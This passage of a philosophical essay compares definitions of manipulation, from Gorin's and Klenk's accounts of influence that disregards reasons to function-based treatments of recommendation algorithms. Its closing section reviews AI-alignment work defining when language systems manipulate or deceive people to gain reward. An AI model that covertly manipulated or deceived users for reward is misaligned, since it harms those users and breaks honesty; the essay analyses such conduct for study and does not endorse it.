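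Subverting someone's reasoning might mean preventing it from serving that person's own ends. That would explain the case of the patient who wanted every possible chance of living longer, but not two other cases that Gorin describes. In one, a doctor uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that accords with the patient's considered judgement. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, although not wrong at all, and the bias leads the patient to a choice that their impaired reasoning couldn't reach. In the other, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, and Jacques ends his life. Jacques reasoned carefully from what he believed and valued, and James did nothing to interfere with that reasoning.

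The remaining option is to say that reasoning is supposed to respond to the reasons there really are. On this view, Jacques's reasoning failed, because God's absence was no good reason to die, and James exploited his mistake. To refute this version, Gorin needed a case in which somebody manipulates a target who has good reasons, sees them and acts on them.

Gorin's example is Candidate Green, who is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win by making that her main issue, so she has pollsters find out what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, and argues for those positions persuasively. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones. Green wins, mostly with the votes of people who oppose her environmental policies, and begins carrying those policies out. The voters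 had good reasons to support her platform and acted on them, but Gorin thinks she still acted manipulatively. Klenk's politician is based on Green but reverses her convictions, arguing soundly for environmental protection without caring about it.

In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie and spends two months earning the friend's trust with sound arguments and sensible advice, but has to leave the country before telling it. Noggle could handle this case as he handles Iago, by treating the good advice as a step in a larger attempt to produce a false belief. Green is harder for him, though he could reply that she may want voters to misjudge her priorities, since Gorin's description doesn't rule that out. The case would test Noggle's account better if Green told anyone who asked that emissions mattered more to her than everything else, but then it would be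 less clear that she was manipulating anyone.

Green may look bad because of what she leaves out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* discusses persuaders who offer sound arguments but withhold information the other person can be expected to find relevant. Green would fit that description if she keeps quiet about her priorities, and so would Bill, who never mentioned the promotion to Ben.

Gorin based his own diagnosis on Mills's comparison of reasons to causal levers. He argued that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever one works best, so Mills should not have defined manipulation as passing off bad reasons as good ones.

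### What fails to track the reasons?

Gorin set out a positive account in another 2014 essay, which Harrison summarises. In ideal rational persuasion, the influencer is motivated by reasons that she believes support the behaviour, her means of influence point to those reasons, and the target acts on them. A manipulator departs from this ideal either by using means that do not track reasons or by aiming at behaviour that he does not believe reasons support. In a case that Klenk quotes from Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, and openly encourages her to start drinking again, although Adams doesn't think Wilson has any reason to drink. In 2018 Gorin described manipulation more briefly as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons".

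To track something is to vary with it. A fuel gauge tracks the fuel in the tank because the needle would be lower if there were less fuel. Gorin's phrase could therefore mean either that the *influence* doesn't vary with the reasons or that the influencer's *choice* of that influence doesn't.

The doctor's mortality figure fails to track reasons, because the patient would have chosen differently if she had heard the survival figure, though her reason to want the treatment would have been the same. Green's arguments are sound and lead voters to real support for her platform, but Green herself isn't tracking reasons. If the polls had favoured worse policies, she would have looked for persuasive things to say about those. Gorin therefore needs the reading on which the influencer, rather than the influence, fails to track reasons, or else has to count Green's consultation with the pollsters as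 part of the process of influence.

Influence can also fail to track reasons even when the influencer chose the message because it seemed true. For example, a teacher might show a class a misleading chart, sincerely believing it accurate. Few people would call the teacher manipulative, and Gorin's word "deliberately" excludes this case. The shop with the car seats is harder to classify. If a fair comparison of crash tests had sold the most seats, the shop would have kept that message and customers would have seen good reasons to buy, but the shop would still have been choosing its messages by sales.

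Klenk objects to accounts that make manipulation depend on whether the influencer cares that the outcome is reasonable for the target. Someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care about the people who read it. If non-manipulative influence required such care, it would have to be altruistic or mutually beneficial, and much honest advertising would count as manipulative.

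Gorin's best answer is that his account doesn't require the marketer to care about anyone. The marketer can believe that the benefits are a reason to take the medicine, and the poster shows readers those benefits. Green, by contrast, thinks the decisive reason to elect her is the climate, but she gives the voters other reasons. On this reply, manipulation depends on whether the influencer offers the reasons that she herself takes to support the action, regardless of what she stands to gain from it.

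This separates the two cases, but it requires Gorin to relax his ideal, because the marketer may only want sales. It also makes a common and respectable way of arguing look suspect. An atheist who cites the parable of the Good Samaritan to persuade a Christian to give to a refugee charity is offering a reason that moves the Christian but not the atheist. Some philosophers would accept this result. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes them, prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept. But if the atheist openly says "you believe this, so consider what follows from it", the appeal hardly seems manipulative. Klenk avoids the problem by asking only whether the influencer cares that the means of influence reveals reasons.

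Harrison raises a problem for accounts that make indifference central to manipulation. Philosophers writing about free will often imagine controllers who design people, perhaps genetically, to want certain things. These controllers might tell people what they had done and take great care that people valued only what was true and desirable. They would not be indifferent to reasons, yet philosophers routinely call them manipulators. Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited the 2014 collection, suspected that these cases are closer to assault or invasion. That seems right for interventions that create or replace a person's values wholesale, because they have little in common with ordinary manipulation such as a guilt trip.

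### The intentions that remain

All of these philosophers keep some role for intention, but their requirements don't simply weaken over time. Kligman and Culver require a deliberate attempt to obtain someone's agreement through pressure. Baron's 2003 paper sets no condition for a single act, because it is about a trait. Her 2014 chapter requires the influencer to intend to get someone to do something, but not to be conscious of that intent or think of it as manipulation.

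Manne's requirement is harder to state because Moore and Klenk describe her view differently. Moore groups her with those who regard manipulation as an intentional attempt to sway behaviour, whereas Klenk cites her for the view that it can be unintentional, or at least unconscious. These descriptions are compatible if Joan is trying to get her relatives to visit without realising it. On that reading, Manne still requires a motive directed at the target, but the influencer might sincerely deny having it.

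Gorin requires more than Baron does. His manipulator must aim at some behaviour and, in the 2018 wording, must also *deliberately* fail to track reasons. Green never set out to avoid good reasons and would have been glad if they had polled well. If she deliberately failed to track reasons, it was only in the sense that she knew she was choosing her positions by their popularity.

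## Manipulation as careless influence, 2020 to 2021

Gorin's wording fits Candidate Green awkwardly. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition that fits her more easily. His *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020) describes manipulation as directed but careless influence.

### An aim and a disregard

A year later, in *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk stated the definition in two parts. An influencer acts manipulatively towards a target if and only if

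- the influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain means, and
- the influencer disregards whether that means reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The first part of the account requires an intention to influence, so accidental influence doesn't count as manipulation. The account doesn't require an intention to mislead.

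The second part applies whether or not the target has any reasons. In one of Klenk's examples, an advertising manager commissions video clips to suggest, without evidence, that a detergent cleans better than its rivals. Buyers have no such reason to choose it, but the manager would be acting manipulatively even if they did, because the clips were never meant to show them a reason. The means of influence can be almost anything, including a gesture or a failure to answer a call. In a case Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, people selling a house bake cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers like the place more.

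Someone can disregard whether their means of influence reveals reasons and still care whether there are any. The school cafeteria manager, for instance, may care very much that children have reason to eat the salad. Klenk thinks people who care about the outcome in this way but not about the process still seem manipulative, while those who care only about the process don't. This is his main difference from Gorin.

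Klenk also disagrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an action is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. Klenk replies that people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. Manipulation comes in degrees for Sunstein, but on Klenk's definition an action either is manipulative or isn't, though it can be more or less wrong.

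The 2020 version of the definition used "only if", which made the two conditions necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. Klenk then argued that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because they meet both conditions, which doesn't follow from that definition. It does follow from the 2021 version, which uses "if and only if".

Neither version settles which reasons count. Little Daniel won't go to bed, so his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he goes now. Klenk calls this manipulative because she doesn't mean to reveal Daniel's reasons for going to bed. But the promise gives Daniel a reason, and she surely wants him to notice it. Klenk's verdict holds only if the relevant reasons are the ones Daniel already had, such as being tired. On that reading, a robber is manipulative too, because his threat is unrelated to any reason the victim already had for handing over a wallet.

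Another of his cases raises the same problem. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden. Suppose there is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart's other commitments, such as his views about whom to trust, prevent him from taking in any of it. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, belongs in office. Klenk was unsure whether this is manipulation. If reasons are considerations that really do favour voting for Biden, Kelly's appeal reveals none and was chosen because it would work, but if they are whatever Bart's own outlook supports, the appeal does reveal a reason to him.

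Both parts of the 2021 definition describe somebody's state of mind. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that nobody can identify one in many cases where algorithms select what people see. Carelessness is easier to identify than a plan to deceive, but it is still an attitude, so the objection applies to the 2021 definition unless the definition can be restated in terms of a system's purpose.

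### Push messages from a meditation app

Klenk suggests judging whether an influence is manipulative by asking what the influencer would have done in different circumstances. He imagines a typical manipulator who wants someone to behave a certain way, chooses a means m, and thinks "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons". The thought need not be conscious.

He applies this counterfactual test to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users push messages called "Mindful Moments". He asks whether the designers would still have chosen these messages if the messages had not revealed to users any reasons for being mindful. If so, it made no difference to the designers whether the messages revealed reasons, and the messages are manipulative. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them at least partly because they revealed reasons.

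Klenk's article reverses these answers. He treats "no" as the sign of manipulation, citing designers who introduced the messages to maximise engagement for commercial reasons. But those designers would presumably have sent the messages whether or not the messages revealed anything, so their answer is "yes". The slip doesn't affect the definition, and his description of the typical manipulator is correct.

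Even with the answers corrected, the test can go wrong. Suppose the designers care only about how often people open the app, and users respond best to messages that explain why a short pause would do them good. The designers would have dropped messages without an explanation because they would have brought fewer people back. Their answer is therefore "no", the same as that of a designer who sincerely wants users to understand the benefits of meditation. To tell the two apart, we have to ask whether each would have been just as happy with messages that explained nothing but brought back as many people.

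### Careless, negligent or indifferent

Klenk has had trouble naming the attitude he has in mind. In 2020 he called it carelessness, in the sense that someone might be careless about what others think of him and make no effort to shape his reputation, even if it happens to be excellent. He did not mean sloppiness or negligence. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he then called it negligence, though only as a term of art. A 2022 chapter describes Iago as scheming, clever and highly deliberate, and in the same passage as "reckless and negligent". Klenk later replaced both words with "indifference" because people had taken "carelessness" to mean laziness.

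Carelessness here means indifference to the other person's reasons, not negligence in the ordinary sense. Iago doesn't care about Othello's reasons, but he hasn't overlooked anything. If manipulation were ordinary negligence, many well-meaning people who explain things badly would count as manipulators, and we would have to describe the most skilled manipulators as negligent, which would be odd.

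*Interpersonal Manipulation* still has one feature of ordinary negligence, a standard of care. Klenk writes that there is a norm of caring whether one's influence helps other people assess their situation, and that manipulators violate it. But he also writes that lovers, parents and bantering friends can manipulate each other in settings that don't require anyone to reveal reasons. These claims are hard to combine, because bantering friends can't manipulate each other by violating a norm that doesn't apply to them. If the norm does apply everywhere, then all manipulation breaches a duty of care, which is hard to reconcile with his view that manipulation is often perfectly legitimate. He would do better to leave the norm out of the definition and use it only to judge when manipulation is wrong. The 2021 definition doesn't mention a duty, so "indifference" suits it better than "negligence".

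It is also unclear whether the indifference has to be deliberate. The 2021 article refers to the manipulator's "intentional lack of care", which sounds like a decision not to care. But in the manuscript, Klenk counts people as manipulators if they sulk or charm because a need to get their way consumes them, perhaps unconsciously. These people haven't decided anything about reasons, so the definition covers them only if disregarding reasons can mean having no intention to reveal those reasons.

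### Two conditionals

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also contains Klenk's most exact version of the counterfactual test, which consists of two conditionals:

- **Negligence I:** If a means of influence had not revealed to the target reasons for doing something, the influencer would have chosen a different means.
- **Negligence II:** If the influencer had chosen a certain means of influence, that means would have revealed reasons to the target.

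Despite their names, the conditionals Negligence I and Negligence II both describe a careful influencer, and manipulators violate them. In Klenk's formula, a manipulator violates one *or* the other, but he writes "and" in the surrounding text.

The second conditional isn't equivalent to the first, though it may look like the first one turned around. "If it's a dog, it's an animal" is equivalent to "if it isn't an animal, it isn't a dog", but conditionals about what would have happened don't always reverse in this way. Suppose a fundraiser sends out a leaflet that clearly explains what a charity needs money for. Her manager likes its design, and if it had explained nothing, he would have told her to send it anyway and she would have obeyed. Negligence II is true of her because the leaflet she chose does reveal reasons, but Negligence I is false because she would have used the same leaflet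 if it hadn't. Epistemologists draw a similar distinction between safety and sensitivity, two ways in which a belief can be connected to the truth.

Klenk added Negligence II because of Mr Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*. In Klenk's example, the only way to influence Spock is to send him written proofs, which necessarily reveal reasons to him, so nobody who influences Spock can violate Negligence I. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock, just as a politician can manipulate voters with sound arguments. We might imagine an officer who sends Spock a flawless proof that the captain's plan will fail, but only to get the captain's job.

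Negligence II doesn't solve the problem. If the officer chose to send a proof, it would reveal reasons to Spock, because proofs always do. The officer therefore satisfies both conditionals and is not a manipulator on this account, whether we join them with "or" or with "and". We could read Negligence II more broadly, as covering whatever means the officer would choose in a range of situations. An officer who would lie to a more gullible colleague would then violate it, but this reading judges how he treats Spock by how he would treat somebody else.

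Klenk's politician, who argues soundly for protecting an environment she doesn't care about, raises the same problem. Her voters are reasonable, so if her arguments had revealed no reasons, they would have failed and she would have chosen different ones. She therefore satisfies Negligence I, and because her arguments are sound, she also satisfies Negligence II. Yet Klenk counts her as a manipulator. As with the push messages, we can fix this by holding the effect constant, because she would have been just as content with empty slogans that won as many votes. This doesn't help with Spock, because only a proof could have the same effect on him.

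A sincere but clumsy teacher raises the opposite problem. She wants her pupils to see why the tilt of the earth causes the seasons, and she chooses a demonstration with a lamp and a globe, but she botches it so badly that nobody sees any reason to believe her. Philosophers usually evaluate a conditional of this kind by considering the situations most like the actual one in which its "if" part is true. Here the "if" part is true in the actual situation, because the demonstration revealed no reasons. She did choose it, so both conditionals are false of her. Klenk's formula therefore wrongly implies that she manipulated her pupils.

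As in her case, both conditionals are false whenever the means someone actually uses reveals no reasons. If "or" joins them, Negligence II is redundant, because everyone who violates it also violates Negligence I. If "and" joins them, all that matters is whether the means in fact revealed reasons. The influencer's attitude is then irrelevant, and the account fails to count anyone who manipulates with sound arguments as a manipulator.

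The natural repair is to make the conditionals depend on what influencers believe. If the teacher had realised that her demonstration would reveal nothing, she would have tried something else. Klenk had already written in 2020 that a persuader need only intend the target to become aware of reasons. He has since said explicitly that a failed attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative, and that an influence with some other aim can be manipulative even if it happens to reveal them.

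A third kind of influencer is sincere but might not have been. A daughter wants her father to stop driving. She shows him the bad results of his eye test because she wants him to see for himself why he should stop. If his eyesight had been fine, she would still have wanted him off the road, and she would have told him how little sleep the family gets when he is out in the car. She satisfies Negligence I, since she would have chosen a different means if the results had revealed no reason to stop. That seems to be the right verdict on what she actually does, but the conditional is too easy to satisfy. It requires only that she would have chosen a different means, even if that means is a guilt trip.

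We could strengthen Negligence I by requiring that the alternative would also have revealed reasons. The daughter would then count as manipulative even while going through an accurate eye test with her father, because she would have guilt-tripped him if she had needed to. It seems fair to criticize her character for that, but not to call this conversation manipulative.

### What explains the choice

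In later work, Klenk asks why the influencer chose a particular means of influence. On this account, influence is manipulative if it has a goal and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons. To avoid manipulation, the aim of revealing reasons has to play a "decisive role" in the choice.

This explanation test handles the clumsy teacher easily, because she chose her demonstration to show her pupils a reason, even though it failed to do so. It also gives the verdict Klenk wanted in the Spock case. The ambitious officer sent a proof because nothing else works on Spock, and he didn't care whether Spock understood anything. An honest officer would also have had to send a proof, so we have to ask why each officer sent anything at all. The honest officer wanted Spock to see that the plan would fail.

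The explanation test also handles the daughter's case better. Suppose she has a sister who shows their father the same eye test, but only because she has noticed that he gives in to anything with numbers in it. Both sisters would have resorted to guilt if his eyesight had been fine. Negligence I is true of both sisters and the strengthened version is false of both, so neither version distinguishes them. The explanation test does, because only the first sister chose the eye test in order to show him a reason. It also does not count the fundraiser as manipulative, because she picked the leaflet for being informative, and what her manager would have made her do played no part in her choice.

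The explanation test is therefore the better of the two definitions, but it depends on something harder to find out, and it is slightly broader than the 2021 wording. A shopkeeper might always use whichever advertisement sells most and be pleased when it turns out to be informative. It would be a little unfair to say that he disregards whether his advertisements reveal reasons, since he does care, just not enough to affect what he does. Under the explanation test he still acts manipulatively, because his concern doesn't explain his choice.

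A harder case is someone who reveals reasons because doing so works. The nutrition app Cronometer emails customers that most users who log at least one activity in the first week keep using the app. Klenk grants that this gives the user a reason, but says that if reasons just happen to be the most reliable way to get people to act, the method is better described as maximising the likelihood of the action. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he adds that manipulators never treat revealing reasons as an end in itself.

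This is a demanding standard. A doctor might explain how a drug works because patients who understand it take it more reliably. She chooses her words to reveal reasons, but for the sake of her patients' health. If that is enough to avoid manipulation, then the politician who reveals reasons to win over reasonable voters avoids it too. If revealing reasons has to be an end in itself, both of them act manipulatively. A robber is in the same position as the politician, since he wants his victim to see a reason only because that will make the victim hand over the wallet. A definition that counts the politician as manipulative is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that robbers are not manipulators because they care about reasons.

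The best way to distinguish the doctor from the politician is to return to the counterfactual and hold the effect constant. If the doctor would happily replace her explanation with a jingle that got as many patients to take the drug, she is no different from the politician. If she would think her patients had lost something, she cares about their understanding for more than its results. So the counterfactual is still evidence of what explains a choice, even though it fails as a definition. Klenk hoped that researchers would build causal models to detect manipulation by comparing what influencers chose with what else they could have chosen.

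Most influencers have several motives, so we need to decide how much of their choice of method the wish to reveal reasons must explain. Klenk once argued that an influencer who maximises something cannot also have that wish, because nobody can intend two incompatible things, such as leaving a room and staying in it. That is true of influencers who will use anything that works, but a shop could first discard every message that gives customers no reason to buy and then use whichever of the rest sells best. The wish to inform would explain why it ruled out some messages, and the wish to sell would explain its final choice.

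Klenk later tentatively suggests a weaker requirement. Revealing reasons need not be the only or the main motive, as long as it contributes to the choice and would go on doing so in a range of other circumstances. This fits the common impression that manipulators may be glad to give reasons but abandon them too easily. Under this requirement, the shop would not be manipulative if it kept its rule when sales fell. The daughter may count as manipulative because she was ready to abandon reasons as soon as they ran out, but that depends on how wide a range of circumstances we consider.

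### Manipulation and bullshit

Klenk compares his account with Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which argues that liars must pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while bullshitters can ignore it. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about his great and blessed country. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot, and he would say something else if that worked better. He isn't trying to give them false beliefs about American history. Klenk's manipulator resembles this orator, while Noggle's resembles the liar, since both try to induce a fault in their target.

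The comparison with bullshit makes it easier to accept that someone can manipulate with good arguments, since bullshit can also happen to be true. It also helps explain Klenk's trouble with the word "careless". Frankfurt asked whether bullshit is always shoddy work, and pointed out that people in advertising, public relations and politics use polls and market research to get every word exactly right, while taking no care over whether what they say is true.

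Still, the two ideas differ. Bullshit is mostly a matter of what people say, whereas the house sellers who baked cookies said nothing. More importantly, someone can be indifferent to reasons without being indifferent to truth. Janice's father might tell the truth about how frightened her mother will be if she goes to New York, but bring it up only because guilt works on Janice. He would then be manipulating her on Klenk's definition, but he would not be bullshitting.

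Frankfurt's and Klenk's distinctions also classify ordinary lies differently. Klenk observes that hardly any fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving. Someone who messages a parent while posing as their child in distress wants money, and would use another method if it paid better. For Frankfurt, this person is still a liar, because the plan depends on the parent believing a particular falsehood. On Klenk's account, the fraudster is indifferent, because they choose a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the parent. His definition of manipulation therefore includes many lies, which Frankfurt carefully distinguished from bullshit.

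Frankfurt's bullshitters also misrepresent what they are up to, even if they don't deceive anyone about the facts. The orator's speech would fail if he announced that he didn't care whether it was true. Klenk's account doesn't require this pretence. Mark, who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the lunch he cooked, can be entirely open about what he is doing.

It is less clear whether manipulation and bullshit differ in how much they depend on context. The philosopher Don Fallis suggested that deception and bullshit both require a context in which people expect truthful assertions. That would explain why an actor who recites the orator's speech on stage isn't bullshitting. Klenk doubts that manipulation needs a comparable context, and thinks that people can bullshit in any context too. The actor example is evidence against his view of bullshit, but he seems right about manipulation.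 Most people would call a man manipulative if he sulked until his partner agreed to spend Christmas with his mother, even in a household where nobody expects reasoned argument.

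## Replacing the aim with a function or an effect, 2014 to 2024

Klenk's explanation test depends on why somebody chose a particular means of influence. We can explain why a daughter shows her father his eye test, but much online influence reaches people without anyone having chosen the message they see. Several philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to define manipulation without reference to anyone's state of mind. Some look at the influence's effect on the target, some at why the influence occurs, and some at both.

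### Describing the influence

The 2014 collection with Baron's and Manne's chapters also contains two accounts of this kind. In *What Is Manipulation?*, Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in a way that makes them fall short of the ideals for such states, and that typically isn't, or in the circumstances probably isn't, in the person's interest. "Directly" seems meant to exclude influence that works by changing a person's options. Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but doesn't mention what the influencer is trying to do.

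In his chapter *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*, Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that gets around or undermines people's rational way of deciding, disrupting ways of choosing that they would endorse if they thought clearly and without error. He accepts that manipulation can happen without a manipulator. On his account, a culture full of advertising could manipulate people into wanting things even if no single advertiser intended the overall effect.

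Unlike Noggle's account, both of these can count the car-seat message as manipulative if the customer's guilt was excessive and buying a second seat did her no good, even though nobody at the shop had thought about guilt.

But people also fall short of ideals by accident. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees someone who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reasoning, and getting drunk would be bad for him. However, the stranger hasn't manipulated him, just as a streak of mud on a wall that happened to look like a bottle wouldn't have.

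### Behaviour that occurs because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson proposed a way to exclude such accidents in their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*, which the Cardiff post summarises. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others are disgusted but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this.

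People who say that this algorithm manipulates its users could mean several things. They might be speaking loosely about the engineer or the company, but in this case neither was trying to manipulate anyone. They might mean what they say, in which case they need a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. Or they might not really know what they mean. Pepp and her colleagues prefer to supply the intention-free concept. On their account, a feature or a piece of behaviour is manipulative only if

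- it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
- that tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

The Instagram algorithm meets both conditions, since part of the reason it shows the videos is that they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. The stranger at dinner fails the second condition, because the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel is no part of the reason he sees it.

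The second condition doesn't mention a mind, but a mind can satisfy it. Iago makes his insinuations because he expects them to work on Othello. An unconscious motive can also satisfy it, as one might in the case of Joan's extravagant presents. The account therefore covers people and algorithms with one idea, which is an advantage over treating machine manipulation as a separate phenomenon.

The account also has some awkward results. Someone who constantly tries to make other people feel guilty, but is so bad at it that nobody ever does, would not be behaving manipulatively, because the behaviour has no tendency to bypass anyone's reasoning. And if dog breeders have favoured spaniels with appealing eyes for generations, a spaniel's eyes look the way they do partly because they make people feel affection. The account then seems to imply that the dog is literally manipulating its owner. Defenders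 of the account could answer that affection for a dog doesn't bypass rational decision-making in the relevant sense, but they would then have to explain what that sense is.

### What gives a message its function

The second condition resembles the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of biological functions, which holds that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is their function.

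Klenk uses functions to extend the indifference view to machines. We can ask what a video site's "watch next" button is for without asking what anyone had in mind. On the *functional reading* of his account, the button is manipulative if its function is to get people to do something and revealing reasons isn't its function. Unlike Pepp and her colleagues, Klenk doesn't require that the button bypass anybody's reasoning.

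The functional reading also helps with a problem that Klenk had raised about his own view. In 2020, he argued that technology can't care about people's reasons, and so is manipulative whatever it does. Two years later, in a note to his chapter on injustice, he was no longer sure, and thought this inability might instead mean that technology is neither manipulative nor non-manipulative, much as a stone is neither polite nor rude. On the functional reading, neither conclusion follows. A smoke alarm can't care about anything, but its function is to alert people to a fire, which is a good reason to leave the building. Its noise is an attempt to influence them only in a functional sense, and is not manipulative.

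The account then depends on what determines an artefact's function. Klenk mentions that an artefact can have a goal because of its *use plan*, the way people are supposed to use it to get what they want, or because of its *affordances*, the behaviour it makes easier or more likely. Affordances seem too broad a criterion. Almost any object makes some behaviour more likely, including the streak of mud that looks like a bottle, so accidental influence would count as having a goal.

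That leaves design, use and selection by feedback, which can assign different functions to the same thing. A software company might design a countdown timer for online auctions. Bidders need to know when bidding closes, so the timer's designed function is to show them something relevant. A shop then uses the same timer to hurry customers into buying a car seat that will cost the same tomorrow. Finally, a testing tool tries the timer on some customers and keeps it because it increases sales. If design fixes the function, the timer's function is to reveal a reason, even in the shop, which is surely wrong. Use is a better criterion when someone at the shop has decided what to do with the timer. If the tool both generated the idea and put it into practice, there may be no such decision, and selection by feedback is the natural candidate.

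### An automated test with two messages

The following figures are invented. A shop's testing tool shows 1,000 visitors a message comparing the crash-test results of several car seats, and 80 of them (8%) buy a seat. It shows another 1,000 visitors a false countdown timer, and 110 of them (11%) buy one. The tool then automatically shows the timer to everybody.

Although the tool recorded only purchases, it selected the timer for bypassing customers' reasoning as well as for selling seats. A toy described by the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober helps to show why. Balls fall through a series of sieves until only the smallest reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it doesn't select them *for* being green, because their colour doesn't help them through the holes. Hurrying customers does help to keep the timer in use, because that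 is how the timer makes the extra sales. Pepp and her colleagues can therefore count the timer as manipulative, and so can Klenk, since the tool didn't keep it for showing anyone a reason.

If the figures were reversed, so that the informative message sold to 11% of visitors and the timer to 8%, the tool would keep the informative message. For Pepp and her colleagues, this message isn't manipulative, because it doesn't bypass customers' decision-making. For Klenk, the answer depends on what we count as the message's function. The tool would have kept anything that sold as well, so the message's function might be only to sell. In that case, the message is as careless as the timer was. Klenk's treatment of Cronometer, the nutrition app that gives its users a reason because doing so gets them to act, suggests that he would accept this.

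But the point about Sober's toy also applies to the informative message. If hurrying people helps to explain why the timer survived, then informing people helps to explain why the comparison survived. If we count the way a message works as part of its function when the result is bad, we must also count it when the result is good. Revealing reasons is then one of the functions of the informative message, so that message isn't careless influence.

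It seems better to judge the message and the tool separately. If a new timer reached 12% the following month, the tool would drop the comparison at once. The tool always selects messages without regard to reasons, but customers get a message that works by hurrying them only when the timer scores higher.

This also affects how one might detect indifference. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of manipulation. That comparison would flag the timer, but it would not detect the tool's indifference when the figures are reversed, because a tool that aimed to inform customers might have chosen the same message.

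Selection by feedback also makes function depend on history, sometimes in odd ways. If the tool had tried each message on only 100 visitors, the result might have been 8 purchases against 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. The timer might then have been selected even if it had no real tendency to sell more seats, so no such tendency would explain why it was there. History also matters within the trial itself. If a program generated the timer at random, the first 1,000 visitors saw it before it had succeeded at anything. It hurried them exactly as it hurried later customers, but it had not yet acquired the function of hurrying anyone. An account based on effects can say that the timer manipulated both groups, whereas one based on selection has to distinguish between them.

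### Benefits and incentives

Computer scientists have mostly looked at what a system's objective rewards, which they can often find out without reconstructing its history. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a language system's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that

- benefits the system, and
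- results from bypassed rational deliberation, from a faulty mental state, or from pressure, meaning a cost that the system imposes for not doing as it says.

Since it's unclear what would be good for software, they suggest measuring benefit by its training objective, for instance as higher reward. Alternatively, one could infer an objective from how the system behaves in situations unlike its training. They adapted the idea from research on animal signals, where biologists call a signal deceptive if the receiver's mistaken response benefits the signaller, whether or not the animal intends anything. The approach was still in use in 2025, at least for deception, when the survey *AI Deception* based its definition on animal signalling and described systems that produce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit them.

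The benefit condition is meant to separate manipulation from error, but as written it doesn't quite do so, because an error can also benefit the system. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has made a mistake, while one that invents a shortage and thereby increases its reward has done something its objective encourages. But if a glitch makes the chatbot overstate a car seat's safety rating once, and the customer buys the seat, the system benefits just as much as if it had learned to exaggerate.

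Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It seems to cover jokes that depend on a momentary false belief and stories that play on the emotions, although they think a system that makes clear it is entertaining people might not count. For safety, they preferred a definition that covers too much to one that covers too little. Klenk objects that a definition made of alternatives doesn't show designers what the cases have in common, and that a measure against one type of manipulation may do nothing about another. For example, labelling a message as computer-generated won't relieve the pressure the message puts on someone.

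In Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the discussion turns on four features that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that links a system's decisions to the things they affect and to whatever the system is optimising. If a path from a decision to the reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. For the shop's timer, the path would be:

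timer → belief that the offer is ending → purchase

A system may not follow its incentives, so Carroll and colleagues also ask whether it has *intent*, which they define by behaviour. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require thought, so even a table of stored answers could qualify if a perfect planner had filled it in. One possible test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A tool shows a simple form of this if it drops the timer when the timer stops selling seats.

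Carroll and colleagues add intent because of a case very like the trial period. Many learning systems explore, trying out behaviour to see what happens. Suppose a system does something covert and harmful while exploring, and its objective happens to reward that behaviour. A definition based only on incentives, covertness and harm would call this manipulation, but they think it seems accidental unless the system does it consistently. Here they agree with the selection-based account and disagree with Kenton and colleagues, whose definition depends only on the response and its benefit.

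Under their own definition, a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition leaves out harm, because deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful quickly becomes a political argument. It also avoids treating all deliberate influence as manipulation. For example, a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

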